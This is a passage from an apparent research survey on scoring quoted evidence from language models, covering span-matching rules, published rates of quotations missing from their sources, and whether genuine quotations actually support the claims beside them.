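Most messages contain several gold spans, so the program also needs a rule for which quotations to compare with which spans. Suppose annotators marked "stopped taking the pills" and "could not afford them" in the patient's message, and a model returns "could not afford them" and "not afford them". Under the rule in *STaR-DRO*, a quotation is a true positive if it matches any gold span. Both quotations match the span about money, so the program counts two true positives, no false positives and one missed span. Precision is 1, recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.8, although the model found only one of the two passages. If each gold span can match only one quotation, there is one true positive, one false positive and one missed span, and F1 falls to 0.5.

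One-to-one pairing prevents this double counting. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) uses a greedy method, which repeatedly takes the most similar pair whose members are both still unmatched. *Evaluating Multi-Dimensional Generalization of Large Language Models in Temporal Extraction Tasks* (2026) uses the Hungarian method, which finds the set of pairs with the highest total similarity.

The two methods can give different results when quotations are badly cut. Suppose the model had instead returned "taking the pills because I could" and "the pills because I". These are the token F1 scores:

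| Quotation | "stopped taking the pills" | "could not afford them" |
|---|---|---|
| "taking the pills because I could" | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| "the pills because I" | 0.5 | 0 |

The greedy method takes the 0.6 and is left with the 0, for a total of 0.6. The Hungarian method first subtracts each score from 1, which gives 0.4 and 0.8 in the upper row and 0.5 and 1 in the lower. It then subtracts each row's lowest value from that row, leaving 0 and 0.4 in the upper row and 0 and 0.5 in the lower. Doing the same for the columns leaves 0 and 0 in the upper row and 0 and 0.1 in the lower. It can now choose one zero in each row and column, which pairs the longer quotation with "could not afford them" and the shorter with "stopped taking the pills". The total is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. Larger tables may need further adjustments before such a set of zeros appears, but the method is still far quicker than trying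 all 3.6 million ways to pair ten quotations with ten gold spans.

A person would probably pair the longer quotation with "stopped taking the pills", as the greedy method does. The Hungarian method guarantees the highest total but not the most natural pairing. When the quotations are reasonably accurate and do not overlap each other, the two methods usually agree.

*STAR-OPD* (2026) extracts opinions from reviews. To score them, it pairs predicted and gold records by what the opinion is about and whether it is positive, then compares the quoted words. It doesn't use the quoted words for pairing because small differences in their boundaries can change which records are paired. This method would also suit evidence for labels, where a program can compare quotations that have the same label.

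After pairing, the score also depends on what the program divides the total similarity by. *Evaluating Multi-Dimensional Generalization of Large Language Models in Temporal Extraction Tasks* divides it by the number of predictions to get precision and by the number of gold spans to get recall. In the example, the total of 0.7 gives 0.35 for both. *Beyond Unimodal Shortcuts* (2026), which uses the scores to reward a model during training, averages over the matched pairs only. Used alone, that average would be perfect for a model that found one of ten gold spans and returned nothing else.

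### How much the rule changes a score

Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026), in *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, measured how the matching rule affects scores. They had five models, including GPT-5.4, extract facts from 52 scientific articles, then scored the same outputs in three ways. Strict scoring accepts only an exact match. Medium scoring also accepts a correct answer with extra detail, and lenient scoring also accepts one with some detail missing.

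| Task (average F1 in %) | Strict | Medium | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact about a study, such as its location | 53.4 | 65.5 | 78.2 |
| Linked facts, such as each group of participants with its size | 20.7 | 42.7 | 71.3 |
| Variables linked to units, methods or results | 35.8 | 42.5 | 47.2 |
| A final count or average of study details across articles | 39.0 | 39.0 | 39.0 |

On the open-ended task of linking facts about a study, the models do poorly under strict scoring and fairly well under lenient scoring. The large difference means most of their failures under strict scoring were near misses. On the task with variables, even the lenient score is below 50, so many answers were wrong in substance. Reporting both scores helps readers distinguish near misses from wrong answers.

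These figures relate only indirectly to quotations. An LLM judge, a language model used as a grader, decided which answers matched, so even "strict" matches did not have to be identical strings. The judge could count "USA" as the same fact as "United States", whereas a quotation with that change would be absent from the source. In a sample of 100 pairs, the judge's decisions matched those of two people in 85% of the cases where the two people agreed. The figures are also averages over the five models, so they do not show whether a different rule would have changed which model came first.

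The gap between strict and lenient scores also varies with the subject. *ProgGen* found that giving half credit for overlaps raised F1 by about 3 points on general texts and about 10 on specialist ones. It attributes the larger gain to the difficulty of marking precise boundaries in specialist fields. Strict scores alone may therefore exaggerate how much worse a model is at medicine than at news.

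### How much the human reference changes a score

Using a different set of human labels can also change the score for the same outputs. Kulshreshtha and colleagues could test this because their dataset had several sets of labels for the same texts: those of annotators A and B, the gold labels released with the dataset, and labels by expert reviewers for about a tenth of the texts. They treated A and B as two systems and scored both against the gold labels and against the expert labels.

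| Output scored (strict F1) | Against the shipped gold labels | Against the reviewers' labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 91.62 | 86.67 | −4.95 |
| Annotator B | 88.79 | 86.79 | −2.00 |

Annotator A led B by 2.83 points under the shipped labels, but the two were nearly tied under the reviewers' labels. In Hindi, A's score fell by 7.55 points and A dropped from first to second, though B's lead was not statistically significant.

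The shipped labels favoured A because of an undocumented default. When A and B disagreed and nobody adjudicated, the software kept A's version in 98.7% of cases, so part of A's score came from comparing A's labels with a copy of themselves. Kulshreshtha and colleagues tried to remove this effect by using only the texts whose gold labels copied neither annotator, but 135 texts were too few to give a clear answer. They scored people rather than models, so the size of the effect for models is unknown. A model could still gain an unfair advantage if its boundaries happened to resemble A's.

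The gold labels can also be wrong. When medically trained raters reviewed the errors of Shafran and colleagues' model, they sided with the model in about 19–38% of cases, depending on the task, even though the gold labels combined the work of three annotators. A difference of two or three points between models may therefore be a poor guide to which one finds evidence better.

### The case for each rule

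Exact boundary matching is the right test when a program will act on the span without human review. If software that removes personal details marks "12 Harbour Road" instead of "Flat 4B, 12 Harbour Road", the flat number stays visible. Exact boundary matching also needs no threshold, and a model cannot raise its score by quoting more than necessary. Ding and colleagues note that it remains the standard for extracting spans.

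Recski and colleagues argue that exact matching is a poor test for evidence. In their example, 100 characters of text contain two gold spans of 45 characters with a gap of ten between them, and a system marks all 100. Its only mistake is to include the gap, but exact matching gives it zero for both precision and recall. They prefer word-level scores, which pool all the words in the gold spans and all the words in the predicted spans before comparing them, so the way the words are divided into spans doesn't affect the score. This gives the system a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1.

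This argument is convincing for quotations that a person will read. But pooling the words gives long passages more weight. If the gold spans are a 100-word paragraph and a four-word exception to it, a model that quotes only the paragraph still has a recall of 0.96, even though a reader might consider the exception the most important part.

Recski and colleagues also use two measures that score each span separately. Containment @ *t* is the share of predicted spans that have at least a proportion *t* of their text inside gold text. Coverage @ *t* is the share of gold spans that have at least a proportion *t* of their text covered by the predictions. In the pills example, 68% of the characters in (a) lie in the gold span, so (a) counts towards Containment @ 0.5 but not Containment @ 0.8. It also covers the whole gold span. Containment matters more to someone who wants quotations without padding,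 and Coverage matters more to someone who must not miss anything.

The best system in their test depends on which measure one uses:

| System (scores in %) | Word-level F1 | Containment @ 1 | Coverage @ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small extractor trained for the task | 53.6 | 27.3 | 35.9 |
| GLM-5 | 48.7 | 52.9 | 20.5 |
| Nemotron-120B, prompted to select more text | 40.7 | 29.9 | 59.0 |

Each of these systems has the highest score in one column. The test contains only 78 gold spans, so the exact figures could easily change with more data, but the systems differ greatly in what they select.

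Lenient rules, such as counting any overlap as a match, suit a tool that takes the reader to a passage, because someone who arrives one sentence early will still find it. But they can be far too generous. Ding and colleagues point out that "Cook sold his Texas" would count as a match for "Tim Cook". Competition organisers have also worried about teams exploiting such rules, and NaCTeM's *Evaluation for BioNLP'09 Shared Task* says the organisers might still adjust the definition of an approximate match to reduce abuse.

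Containment has the same weakness. Under the full rule in *STaR-DRO*, a model that quoted every message in full would get a perfect score on messages with at least one gold span, because each quotation would contain all the gold spans in its message. Fodeh and colleagues' best model learned from human-marked spans and so is unlikely to do this, but its span F1 of 87.03% does not measure how closely its quotations fit the evidence. Reporting the average length of the predicted and gold spans would reveal such padding.

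None of the overlap scores takes account of which words are wrong. Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, studied this in air traffic control, where a model had to extract the details of spoken instructions. If it turns "descend flight level 240" into "flight level 250", most of the details are still correct. A weighted average of the details gives 0.68. Chang and colleagues therefore also tried a weighted geometric mean:

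score = exp( Σ *wᵢ* log(ε + *mᵢ*) / Σ *wᵢ* )

Here *mᵢ* is 1 if detail *i* is correct and 0 if not, *wᵢ* is its importance according to air traffic controllers, and ε is 0.00001. One serious error brings the whole score close to zero. For example, an output with the wrong flight level scores 0.02. Controllers rated 200 outputs for acceptability, and their ratings correlated at 0.68 with this score, 0.59 with the weighted average and 0.44 with ordinary F1.

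This is a good argument for being strict about a quotation's content rather than its boundaries. For most quoted evidence, it therefore seems best to require that the quotation appears in the source, score its position leniently, and check separately that it includes the negations, numbers and names in the gold span.

### What a report should state

The name of a rule is not enough for another researcher to reproduce a score. A report should give the following details:

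- **The formula.** This includes any threshold, whether lengths are in words or characters, and whether the label has to be right.
- **Positions or strings.** If the program compares positions, the report should say how it found them and what it did when a quotation occurred more than once.
- **Pairing.** The report should say whether one gold span can match several quotations, and how the program chose the pairs.
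- **Averaging.** Suppose a model gets the only gold span in one message right and all nine in another wrong, with nine wrong quotations. Averaging the two messages gives an F1 of 0.5, while adding up the counts first gives 0.1.
- **Documents with no evidence.** In Recski and colleagues' test, 53 of the 100 passages have no gold span. Leaving them out would hide how often a system quotes something irrelevant. If the program averages by document, the report also has to say what score a correct empty answer gets, because the formula for F1 then divides zero by zero.
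- **The human reference.** The report should say who marked the spans, how they settled disagreements, and how well they agreed under the same rule that scores the model.

A reported score should also come with the scoring code. Kulshreshtha and colleagues found that the "partial match" scores in the original evaluation of their dataset were identical to the exact-match scores in all 24 sets of results. The program had located predicted spans by exact string search, which made a partial match almost impossible, and readers could not have discovered this from the description of the metric.

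How a scorer treats absent quotations can change the result as much as the choice of scoring rule. Suppose a test has 100 gold spans and a model returns one quotation for each. Of these, 60 are genuine and match, 20 are genuine but come from the wrong passage, and 20 are absent from the source. Of the absent ones, 18 are similar enough to the gold span to pass a lenient string comparison.

| Treatment of the 20 absent quotations | Precision | Recall | F1 |
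|---|---|---|---|
| Compare strings without checking existence | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Leave out the quotations and their gold spans | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Leave out the quotations but keep the gold spans | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Count the quotations as wrong | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Counting absent quotations as wrong is the most sensible choice for the main score, because the user asked for evidence and did not get it. Leaving them out also makes the test easier, since models are more likely to miscopy awkward text. Answers that a program cannot read, such as broken JSON, should count as wrong for the same reasons. Chang and colleagues give unreadable answers a score of zero in their test of whether models notice pilots' errors. If researchers exclude outputs, they should say how many and why, and give the score with those outputs counted as failures. They should also report the share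 of absent quotations separately, because an F1 of 0.60 could come from a model that often miscopies or from one that copies perfectly but often chooses the wrong passage.

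## How often quotations are missing from the source

Published rates of quotations missing from the source range from zero to more than 60%. Some of this range reflects real differences between models. The rest depends on whether researchers counted single quotations or whole answers, how strictly they compared quotations with the source, and whether the model had a source text.

### Small open models with the text in front of them

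The highest rates come from a study of fact-checking in Czech and Slovak. Jarolím and colleagues took claims from readers' comments under online news articles and had annotators find a relevant document for each, which gave 186 claim-document pairs. They then asked sixteen open models to copy verbatim from the document the smallest passages that directly support the claim. Two people also marked the evidence for each claim by highlighting it on a screen, so they could not produce words that were not in the document.

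The share of invalid outputs ranged from 4.3% for Qwen2.5-72B to 61.8% for Mixtral 8x7B. Jarolím and colleagues attribute these failures to models not copying the evidence verbatim. These are percentages of claim–document pairs, and a model could return several quotations for one pair. Jarolím and colleagues do not say whether one bad quotation made the whole output invalid, or how the program treated small differences in spacing or quotation marks.

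Larger models tended to produce fewer invalid outputs, with many exceptions. Llama-3.1-8B failed on 13.4% of the pairs and the larger Llama-3.3-70B on 27.4%. Three models with 32 billion parameters failed on 16.7%, 28.5% and 35.5%. The worst result came from Mixtral 8x7B, which is not one of the smallest models. The paper lists it as having 7 billion parameters, but it has about 47 billion in total. With only 186 pairs, a rate of 30% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the order of the eight models between 24% and 36% means little.

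Sampath and colleagues counted single quotations instead. In their *SEER* test, models had to quote the words that express emotion in 200 sentences from podcasts and spoken monologues. A program then searched the transcript for each quotation, ignoring punctuation and capitals, so any quotation it didn't find must have differed in wording or spacing. Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) had the highest share of absent quotations, at 16.3%, followed by Llama-3.1-8B at 15.2% and Llama-3.2-3B at 12.3%. Asking the models to reason first made little difference.

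When models tagged the emotional words instead of quoting them, at most 5% of the marked spans were missing from the source. This lower rate may come from the size of the models rather than the format. Sampath and colleagues used tagging only with models of at least 14 billion parameters, after smaller ones had failed a preliminary test, and the three worst models at quoting all have 8 billion or fewer.

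The preliminary tests also included plain copying, with passages of one to ten simple sentences such as "A clock shows the time." Llama-3.1-8B copied every passage exactly, while Phi-4-mini copied only 71% of them exactly. But Llama-3.1-8B misquoted about one time in seven when it had to find emotion in real speech. One possible reason is that spontaneous speech contains false starts and odd grammar, which are harder to copy. Another is that a model that has just interpreted a sentence may write down its interpretation instead of the speaker's words. Asking the model to copy the real transcripts without looking for emotion would separate the two explanations.

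### What leaving out the failures does to a score

Jarolím and colleagues also measured how well the models' evidence agreed with the passages people chose. They removed common words, paired the passages by the Hungarian method and averaged the token F1 of the pairs. On a scale of 0 to 100, the two human annotators scored only 48 against each other, while passages chosen at random scored 10. Two models, Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-R1-32B, scored 56 and 55 against one of the annotators, which would suggest that they agree with a person better than another person does.

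But a model's score covers only the pairs for which its output was valid. Qwen3-14B had 75 invalid outputs, so its score of 56 covers only the other 111 pairs. The table compares the published scores with a rough recalculation that scores every invalid output as zero.

| Model | Invalid outputs | F1 on valid outputs | F1 with invalid outputs as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 40.3% | 56 | 33 |
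| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 28.5% | 55 | 39 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 61.8% | 52 | 20 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 24.2% | 48 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.3% | 43 | 41 |

Qwen3-14B falls from first place to about sixth of the sixteen models, and Qwen2.5-72B rises from eighth to first. Mixtral 8x7B beats the human agreement score in the published figures even though it failed on most of the pairs.

Leaving out invalid outputs can also favour a model by removing hard documents from its score. Suppose half of the documents are easy and half are hard, and two people agree at 60 on the easy ones and 30 on the hard ones, which gives an overall agreement of 45. A model that is exactly as good as a person, but produces no valid quotations from the hard documents, would score 60. Jarolím and colleagues warn of this bias, and say they left out the invalid outputs so that they could compare models on the same documents. To make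 the comparison with people fair as well, they could calculate human agreement separately on each model's valid pairs.

Qwen3-14B scored 35 and DeepSeek-R1-32B scored 33 against the other annotator, who used a different highlighting tool. Every model scored higher against the first annotator, so the tool may have influenced how much text people marked.

### When two searches give different rates

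Wang's two searches disagreed, which shows that the rate of missing quotations also depends on the search program. The first search was the filter that kept facts with unverified quotations out of the collection.

The extracting model, Xiaomi's mimo-v2.5, received a short encyclopaedia entry and a list of 25 possible facts, such as the lowest temperature a plant tolerates. For each fact, it could give a value with a quotation or leave the field blank. The table shows the results for these fields.

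| Outcome | Number of fields | Share of all fields | Share of fields the model filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 5,745,167 | 53.0% | 84.7% |
| Quotation not found | 1,025,226 | 9.5% | 15.1% |
| Value not allowed | 9,546 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Left blank | 4,062,439 | 37.5% | |

Wang reports the rejections as 9.46% of all fields. The 15.1% figure is a better measure of how often a model misquotes because it excludes blank fields, which contain no quotation to get wrong. A model that left more fields blank would have a lower rate on Wang's measure even if it copied no more accurately.

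The second search found only 90.12% of the stored quotations. Of the misses, 37% were quotations about whether an entry mentions protection under CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species. The model often took these quotations from the summary card, which the search did not cover, and the search found only 20.2% of them. Without them, the share found rises to 93.49%, and Wang concludes that the true rate is higher still.

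The backslashes in the stored JSON may explain much of the rest, but the paper does not count the quotations that contain a quotation mark. Even if every quotation from the card failed, the backslashes would have to explain about 290,000 misses. That is one in every 19 stored quotations, which would be surprisingly many given that they average only 17 characters. Removing the backslashes and repeating the search would show how many misses they cause.

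The filter probably searched more text than the paper describes. According to the paper, it searched only the seven sections of the encyclopaedia entry, but about 246,000 stored quotations are labelled as coming from the summary card. A filter limited to the seven sections would have rejected any quotation found only on the card.

The missing 9.88% therefore measures disagreement between two searches, and is weak evidence of how well the model copied. The checker's errors alone can produce a high rate. If 2% of a model's quotations are absent from the source and the checker wrongly rejects 10% of the genuine ones, the reported rate will be 11.8%. Researchers can detect this problem by running the checker on passages that a program has copied directly from the source, since any rejection must then be a mistake. They can also check a few hundred of the rejected quotations by hand.

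Another language model, Qwen3.6-plus, wrote the encyclopaedia entries from catalogues of species. Finding a quotation in an entry therefore shows only that the quoting model copied Qwen3.6-plus's text. If Qwen3.6-plus wrongly described a plant as harmless to cats, a quotation of that description would still pass. Machine-written prose may also be easier to copy than a patient's message, since it consists largely of wording that language models are likely to produce, so the rejection rate on text written by people could be higher than 15%.

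### Altered quotations in answers about news

Journalists checked quotations by hand for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions, in 14 languages. The assistants could search the web, and each question included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible.

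Journalists reviewed 2,709 answers, of which 1,053 contained a direct quotation. Of those 1,053, 12% had significant problems with quotation accuracy. The rate was highest for Gemini, at 20% of 290 answers, and lowest for Copilot, at 4% of 190. Based on the totals, the combined rate for ChatGPT and Perplexity works out to roughly 10%.

Some of the quotations look like paraphrases in quotation marks. Asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity quoted a union leader as saying that members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". In the BBC article it cited, she says they "can't afford to have savage pay cuts". Both versions include the figure of £8,000, but nearly every other important word is different. In an answer about Turkey, Perplexity replaced a statement that the criteria for joining the EU "are not up for negotiation" with one that they "remain unmet", which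 changes the meaning. The Birmingham answer also contained two quotations that the reviewers could not find anywhere.

The 12% is a share of answers, so it does not measure how many quotations were missing from their sources. An answer with three quotations counts once, whether one of them is wrong or all three. If every answer had three, the 12% could correspond to as few as 4% of the quotations. The figure also includes genuine words attributed to the wrong person. For instance, ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with a remark by Ukraine's economy minister, although the article it cited named the right speaker. The figure leaves out problems that reviewers considered minor, which a search for exact words would count.

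An earlier BBC study, published in February 2025, did count quotations. It found that 13% of those that assistants took from BBC articles had different wording or did not appear in the article, according to Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses*. The 13% and 12% figures don't show whether anything improved, because the two studies measured different things. These seem to be the latest figures from either organisation. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), which reports a speech and appeal from July 2026, still cites the October 2025 study.

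### Misquotations in print, and quotations from memory

In May 2026, five days after Steven Rosenbaum's book about AI and truth, *The Future of Truth*, came out, a *New York Times* reporter asked him for the source of one quotation. The newspaper soon reported that AI had made up quotations in the book. In *I wrote The Future of Truth* (2026), Rosenbaum says that 26 quotations did not hold up. One was a remark that the journalist Kara Swisher had never made.

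Rosenbaum used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine the language, and says that the AI "fixed" some quotations during editing. The book had five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Editors caught web addresses that led nowhere and false document numbers, but missed misquotations that read well. The book has more than 400 citations, but a citation need not include a quotation, so the 26 errors can't be turned into an error rate.

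When a model alters a quotation during editing, the correct words are in the earlier draft, so a program could catch the change by comparing everything inside quotation marks before and after each edit. That check would not work for a quotation that a model wrote from memory, because there is no earlier version to compare it with. Someone would have to find the original interview or article, or ask the person quoted.

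In June 2026, the technology news site Techdirt reported that a website called News-USA Today had quoted five nonexistent experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, within two months. People can also turn a model's summary into a quotation. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, a running list of such mistakes, reports that the *New York Times* printed an AI summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, as a quotation from him. The model may have offered the text only as a summary.

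Quotations are missing from the source far more often when a model quotes from memory than when it quotes from a document. In the test of Canadian statutes by Xu and colleagues, about 20% of the small model's quotations were not found by the search when it had the statute, and 83% when it did not. Averaging the two rates would hide this difference. News assistants can mix both kinds of quotation in a single answer, copying one from a page they have just retrieved and recalling another from training, and readers cannot tell which is which.

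### Why the rates differ

Even when the model has the source, the published figures count different things.

| Study | What it counted | What counted as a failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jarolím and colleagues | Outputs, one per claim and document | Invalid output | 4.3–61.8% |
| Sampath and colleagues, three worst models | Quotations | Absent, ignoring capitals and punctuation | 12.3–16.3% |
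| Wang, filter | Fields the model filled | Quotation not found by exact search | 15.1% |
| Wang, second search | Stored quotations | Not found by exact search | 9.9% |
| BBC, as reported by Research Live | Quotations from BBC articles | Altered or not in the article | 13% |
| EBU | Answers with a direct quotation | Significant problem, including a wrong speaker | 12% |

Llama-3.1-8B appears in two of these studies. In the Czech and Slovak test, 13.4% of its outputs were invalid, and in the other study, 15.2% of its quotations were absent from the source. These rates may not be consistent, because the first is per output and the second is per quotation. If each output in the Czech and Slovak test contained three quotations, and a single bad one made the output invalid, a rate of 13.4% per output would mean about 4.7% per quotation. A rate of 15.2% per quotation would make 39% of such outputs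 invalid.

The matching rule can affect the measured rate as much as the unit of counting does, as it did for claude-haiku-4.5 in the clinical test by Zhang and colleagues. Sampath and colleagues would have found more failures if they had counted changes in punctuation.

Language probably has an effect, but Jarolím and colleagues had no English version of their test to compare with the Czech one. Software usually splits Czech into more tokens than English, which gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If a sentence takes 50 tokens in English and 80 in Czech, and the model copies each token correctly with probability 0.999, the chance of a perfect copy falls from 95.1% to 92.3%. Czech words also change their endings with their role in the sentence. A model that quotes only part of a sentence might change "v Praze" (in Prague) to the dictionary form "Praha", and a search for the new form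 would fail. But language cannot be the main cause of the high rates, since Qwen2.5-72B failed on only 4.3% of the same pairs.

Short quotations are easier to copy, but the model's ability and the state of the source text evidently matter more than length. About 15% of the very short quotations in Wang's project failed to match the source, while all of gemini-3.8-flash's much longer ones in the clinical test matched. The guidelines in the clinical test are carefully edited prose, whereas the sentences in *SEER* are computer-generated transcripts of people talking.

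The rate of missing quotations may also depend on the kind of fact the model has to find. A plant's minimum temperature usually appears in the text as a number, which the model can copy. Whether a plant is dangerous to pets may be clear only from several remarks together, and a model that must support that conclusion with one short quotation may write a sentence that sums them up. The data from Wang could show whether this happens if the filter's rejections were available for each kind of fact. The published breakdown covers only the second search, where differences in the location of the evidence obscure the answer.

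### What the figures mean for current models

None of these rates describes the leading models of late 2026. Jarolím et al. and Sampath et al. tested only open models released by 2025, most of them small enough to run on one or two graphics processors. Where the version is known, the assistants in the EBU's study ran on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. In the clinical test, the strongest models quoted almost perfectly, while some smaller models failed on about a third of their quotations.

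The older figures remain relevant to people who use small models. A hospital may run one on its own computers so that patients' messages never leave the building, and a company may choose one because it has millions of documents to process. Results for leading models may not apply to these systems.

A model with a perfect result may still misquote sometimes. gemini-3.8-flash made no errors in 682 quotations, but its true error rate could be as high as 0.44%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a collection the size of Wang's would contain about 24,000 absent quotations. The rate could also be higher on transcribed speech or Czech web pages than on edited English guidelines. Developers can measure it on their own documents at little cost by running a few hundred typical requests and reading the quotations that the search fails to find.

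## Whether a genuine quotation supports the claim

Even a quotation that passes the search may not support the claim beside it. Suppose a guideline contains these two sentences, invented for this example:

`Daily aspirin lowers the risk of a first heart attack in adults with diabetes. In those over 70, the risk of bleeding outweighs this benefit.`

A model can copy the first sentence perfectly and still misuse it:

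- It claims that aspirin prevents heart attacks and strokes. The quotation covers only half of the claim.
- It recommends aspirin to a 75-year-old with diabetes. The next sentence reverses the advice, but the reader sees only the quotation.
- It recommends aspirin to a 50-year-old without diabetes. The quotation is about a different group of people.

A search cannot detect any of these problems, so researchers rely on people or on LLM judges.

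### Following each claim through the checks

The clinical test by Zhang and colleagues measures both whether each quotation is in the source and whether it supports the claim. It uses four US guidelines, on high blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and preventing heart disease. gpt-4o-mini wrote 222 questions, three for each of 74 subsections. In each set, one question asks for a fact, one describes a patient, and one asks how to discuss the options with a patient.

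deepseek-v4-flash chose the relevant guideline sections once for each question, and all fourteen models answered from the same selection. They had to write two or three short sentences and follow each claim with a marker containing the section's identifier and a short verbatim quotation. The answers then went through four steps:

1. **Claims.** A program removes the markers and splits the answer into sentences. deepseek-v4-flash picks out the sentences that make a checkable clinical claim.
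2. **Citation.** The program checks whether each claim has a marker. A marker counts only for the nearest claim before it.
3. **Existence.** The program applies the three-tier matching rule to each quotation.
4. **Support.** An LLM judge reads the claim with the quotations that passed and decides whether they support it fully, partially or not at all, or contradict it.

The table shows the percentage of each model's claims that remain after each check, for seven of the models.

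| Model | Claims | Has a citation | Has a verbatim quotation | At least partial support | Full support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 568 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-5.4 | 536 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 |
| gemini-3.8-flash | 612 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 73.5 |
| claude-opus-5 | 658 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 |
| kimi-k3 | 661 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 345 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 |
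| gpt-4.1-mini | 570 | 49.6 | 36.3 | 31.8 | 13.2 |

Eleven of the fourteen models attached a verbatim quotation to more than 90% of their claims. On that measure, claude-opus-5 and gpt-5.4 were almost equal, but gpt-5.4's quotations fully supported its claims about twice as often. A developer who checked only whether the quotations exist would have no reason to prefer either model.

Many of the weakest models' claims fail before this check because they have no citation. gpt-4.1-mini tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer, so only 49.6% of its claims had one. If each citation marker counted for up to five claims before it, that share would rise to 86.3%, so part of this failure comes from where the model places its citations.

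Zhang and colleagues ran the whole test three times and based their main results on the first run, which was claude-opus-5's worst. The model scored 43.4% and 43.2% in the other two. Across all three runs, it averaged 41.2% and gpt-5.4 averaged 78.4%, so one bad run does not explain the gap between them.

### Four kinds of shortfall

Across all fourteen models, 7,049 claims had at least one verbatim quotation. The judge found that the quotations fully supported 55% of these claims, partially supported 43% and did not support just under 2%. Only two quotations contradicted their claims. Zhang and colleagues sorted the shortfalls into four kinds. The examples in the table are invented, and the shares are for all the models combined.

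| Kind | Quotation | Claim | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition: the claim adds a point that is not in the quotation | Aspirin lowers the risk | Aspirin lowers the risk if started early | 87% |
| Strength inflation: the claim is firmer than the quotation | Doctors may consider a statin | Doctors should prescribe a statin | 9% |
| Scope inflation: the claim covers more people | Adults with diabetes should … | All adults should … | 4% |
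| Causal upgrade: the claim turns an association into a cause | Exercise is linked to lower blood pressure | Exercise lowers blood pressure | 0.4% |

The judge chooses between these by first checking whether the quotation makes the point at all. If it doesn't, the judge labels the shortfall an unsupported addition. So a claim that replaces one group of patients with another is an addition, and only a claim that widens the original group counts as scope inflation. When a claim both adds a point and overstates one, the judge records only the overstatement, so the true share of additions is probably higher than 87%.

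In one case, claude-opus-5 wrote that a pregnant patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. Its supporting quotation contains the dose and the purpose but not the starting time. A doctor who wants to check the starting time has to open the guideline, which the quotation was supposed to make unnecessary.

Overstatements are easier for a reader to notice, because the quotation itself contains the weaker wording, but they are harder to count. The main judge found 40 overstatements in claude-opus-5's answers, while two other judges found 22 and 20.

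### Long claims and evidence left unquoted

claude-opus-5's low score is partly due to the length of its claims, because a longer claim usually contains more points for the quotation to support. Of its claims with a verbatim quotation, 52% have at least 35 words, compared with 29% of gpt-5.4's.

| Length of claim | claude-opus-5, full support | gpt-5.4, full support |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 words | 59.3% | 81.0% |
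| 25 to 34 words | 42.6% | 76.4% |
| 35 words or more | 28.1% | 72.1% |

gpt-5.4 does better at every length. If claude-opus-5 kept its rate in each row but wrote the same mix of lengths as gpt-5.4, its overall rate among these claims would rise from 37.8% to 44.5%. gpt-5.4's is 76.9%, so length explains only about seven of the 39 points between them.

claude-opus-5 quoted 1.18 characters for every character of its claims, almost the same as gemini-3.8-flash, which quoted 1.19 and whose quotations fully supported 73.5% of its claims. So claude-opus-5 also did not quote too little text overall. The two models probably differ more in which words they quote and in how many extra details they put into a claim.

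Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the missing evidence was available. For each claim that was only partly supported because it added something the quotation didn't contain, deepseek-v4-flash read all the guideline sections given to the answering model and copied out any passages that supported the whole claim. A program confirmed that these passages were verbatim. Evidence was found for 316 of claude-opus-5's 345 such claims. With the 244 claims that already had full support, this raised its share of fully supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1% (560 of 658). The share for gpt-5.4 rose from 75.6% to 92.7%.

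Most of the added details therefore seem to come from the guidelines rather than being fabricated. The 85.1% figure may be too high, though, because deepseek-v4-flash both found the passages and judged them sufficient, and no second judge checked its judgments.

The instruction to give a "SHORT verbatim passage" contributed to the problem. When Zhang and colleagues asked instead for a passage that "supports EVERY point the claim makes", the share of claims with full support reached 54.0% for claude-opus-5 and 88.2% for gpt-5.4, and quotations became 27% longer. However, gemini-3.6-flash gained only 1.1 points, and gpt-4.1-mini fell from 13.2% to 8.3% because it attached verbatim quotations to fewer claims. Changing the instruction takes little effort and improves results for a strong model, but claude-opus-5 still left nearly half of its claims without full support.

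### Quotations that justify a label

Quotations given to support labels have the same weakness. In *Show Your Work*, Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026) gave three models the titles and abstracts of 200 cancer trials. The models labelled each trial as open to patients with localised cancer, metastatic cancer (cancer that has spread), both or neither, or answered "unclear". In one condition they gave only a label, and in the other they also had to quote the abstract. Each model labelled every trial three times in each condition.

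| Result (%) | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unclear", label only | 13.8 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| "Unclear", with quotation | 15.7 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| Correct by majority vote, label only | 78.5 | 93.0 | 78.5 |
| Correct by majority vote, with quotation | 77.5 | 91.0 | 72.5 |
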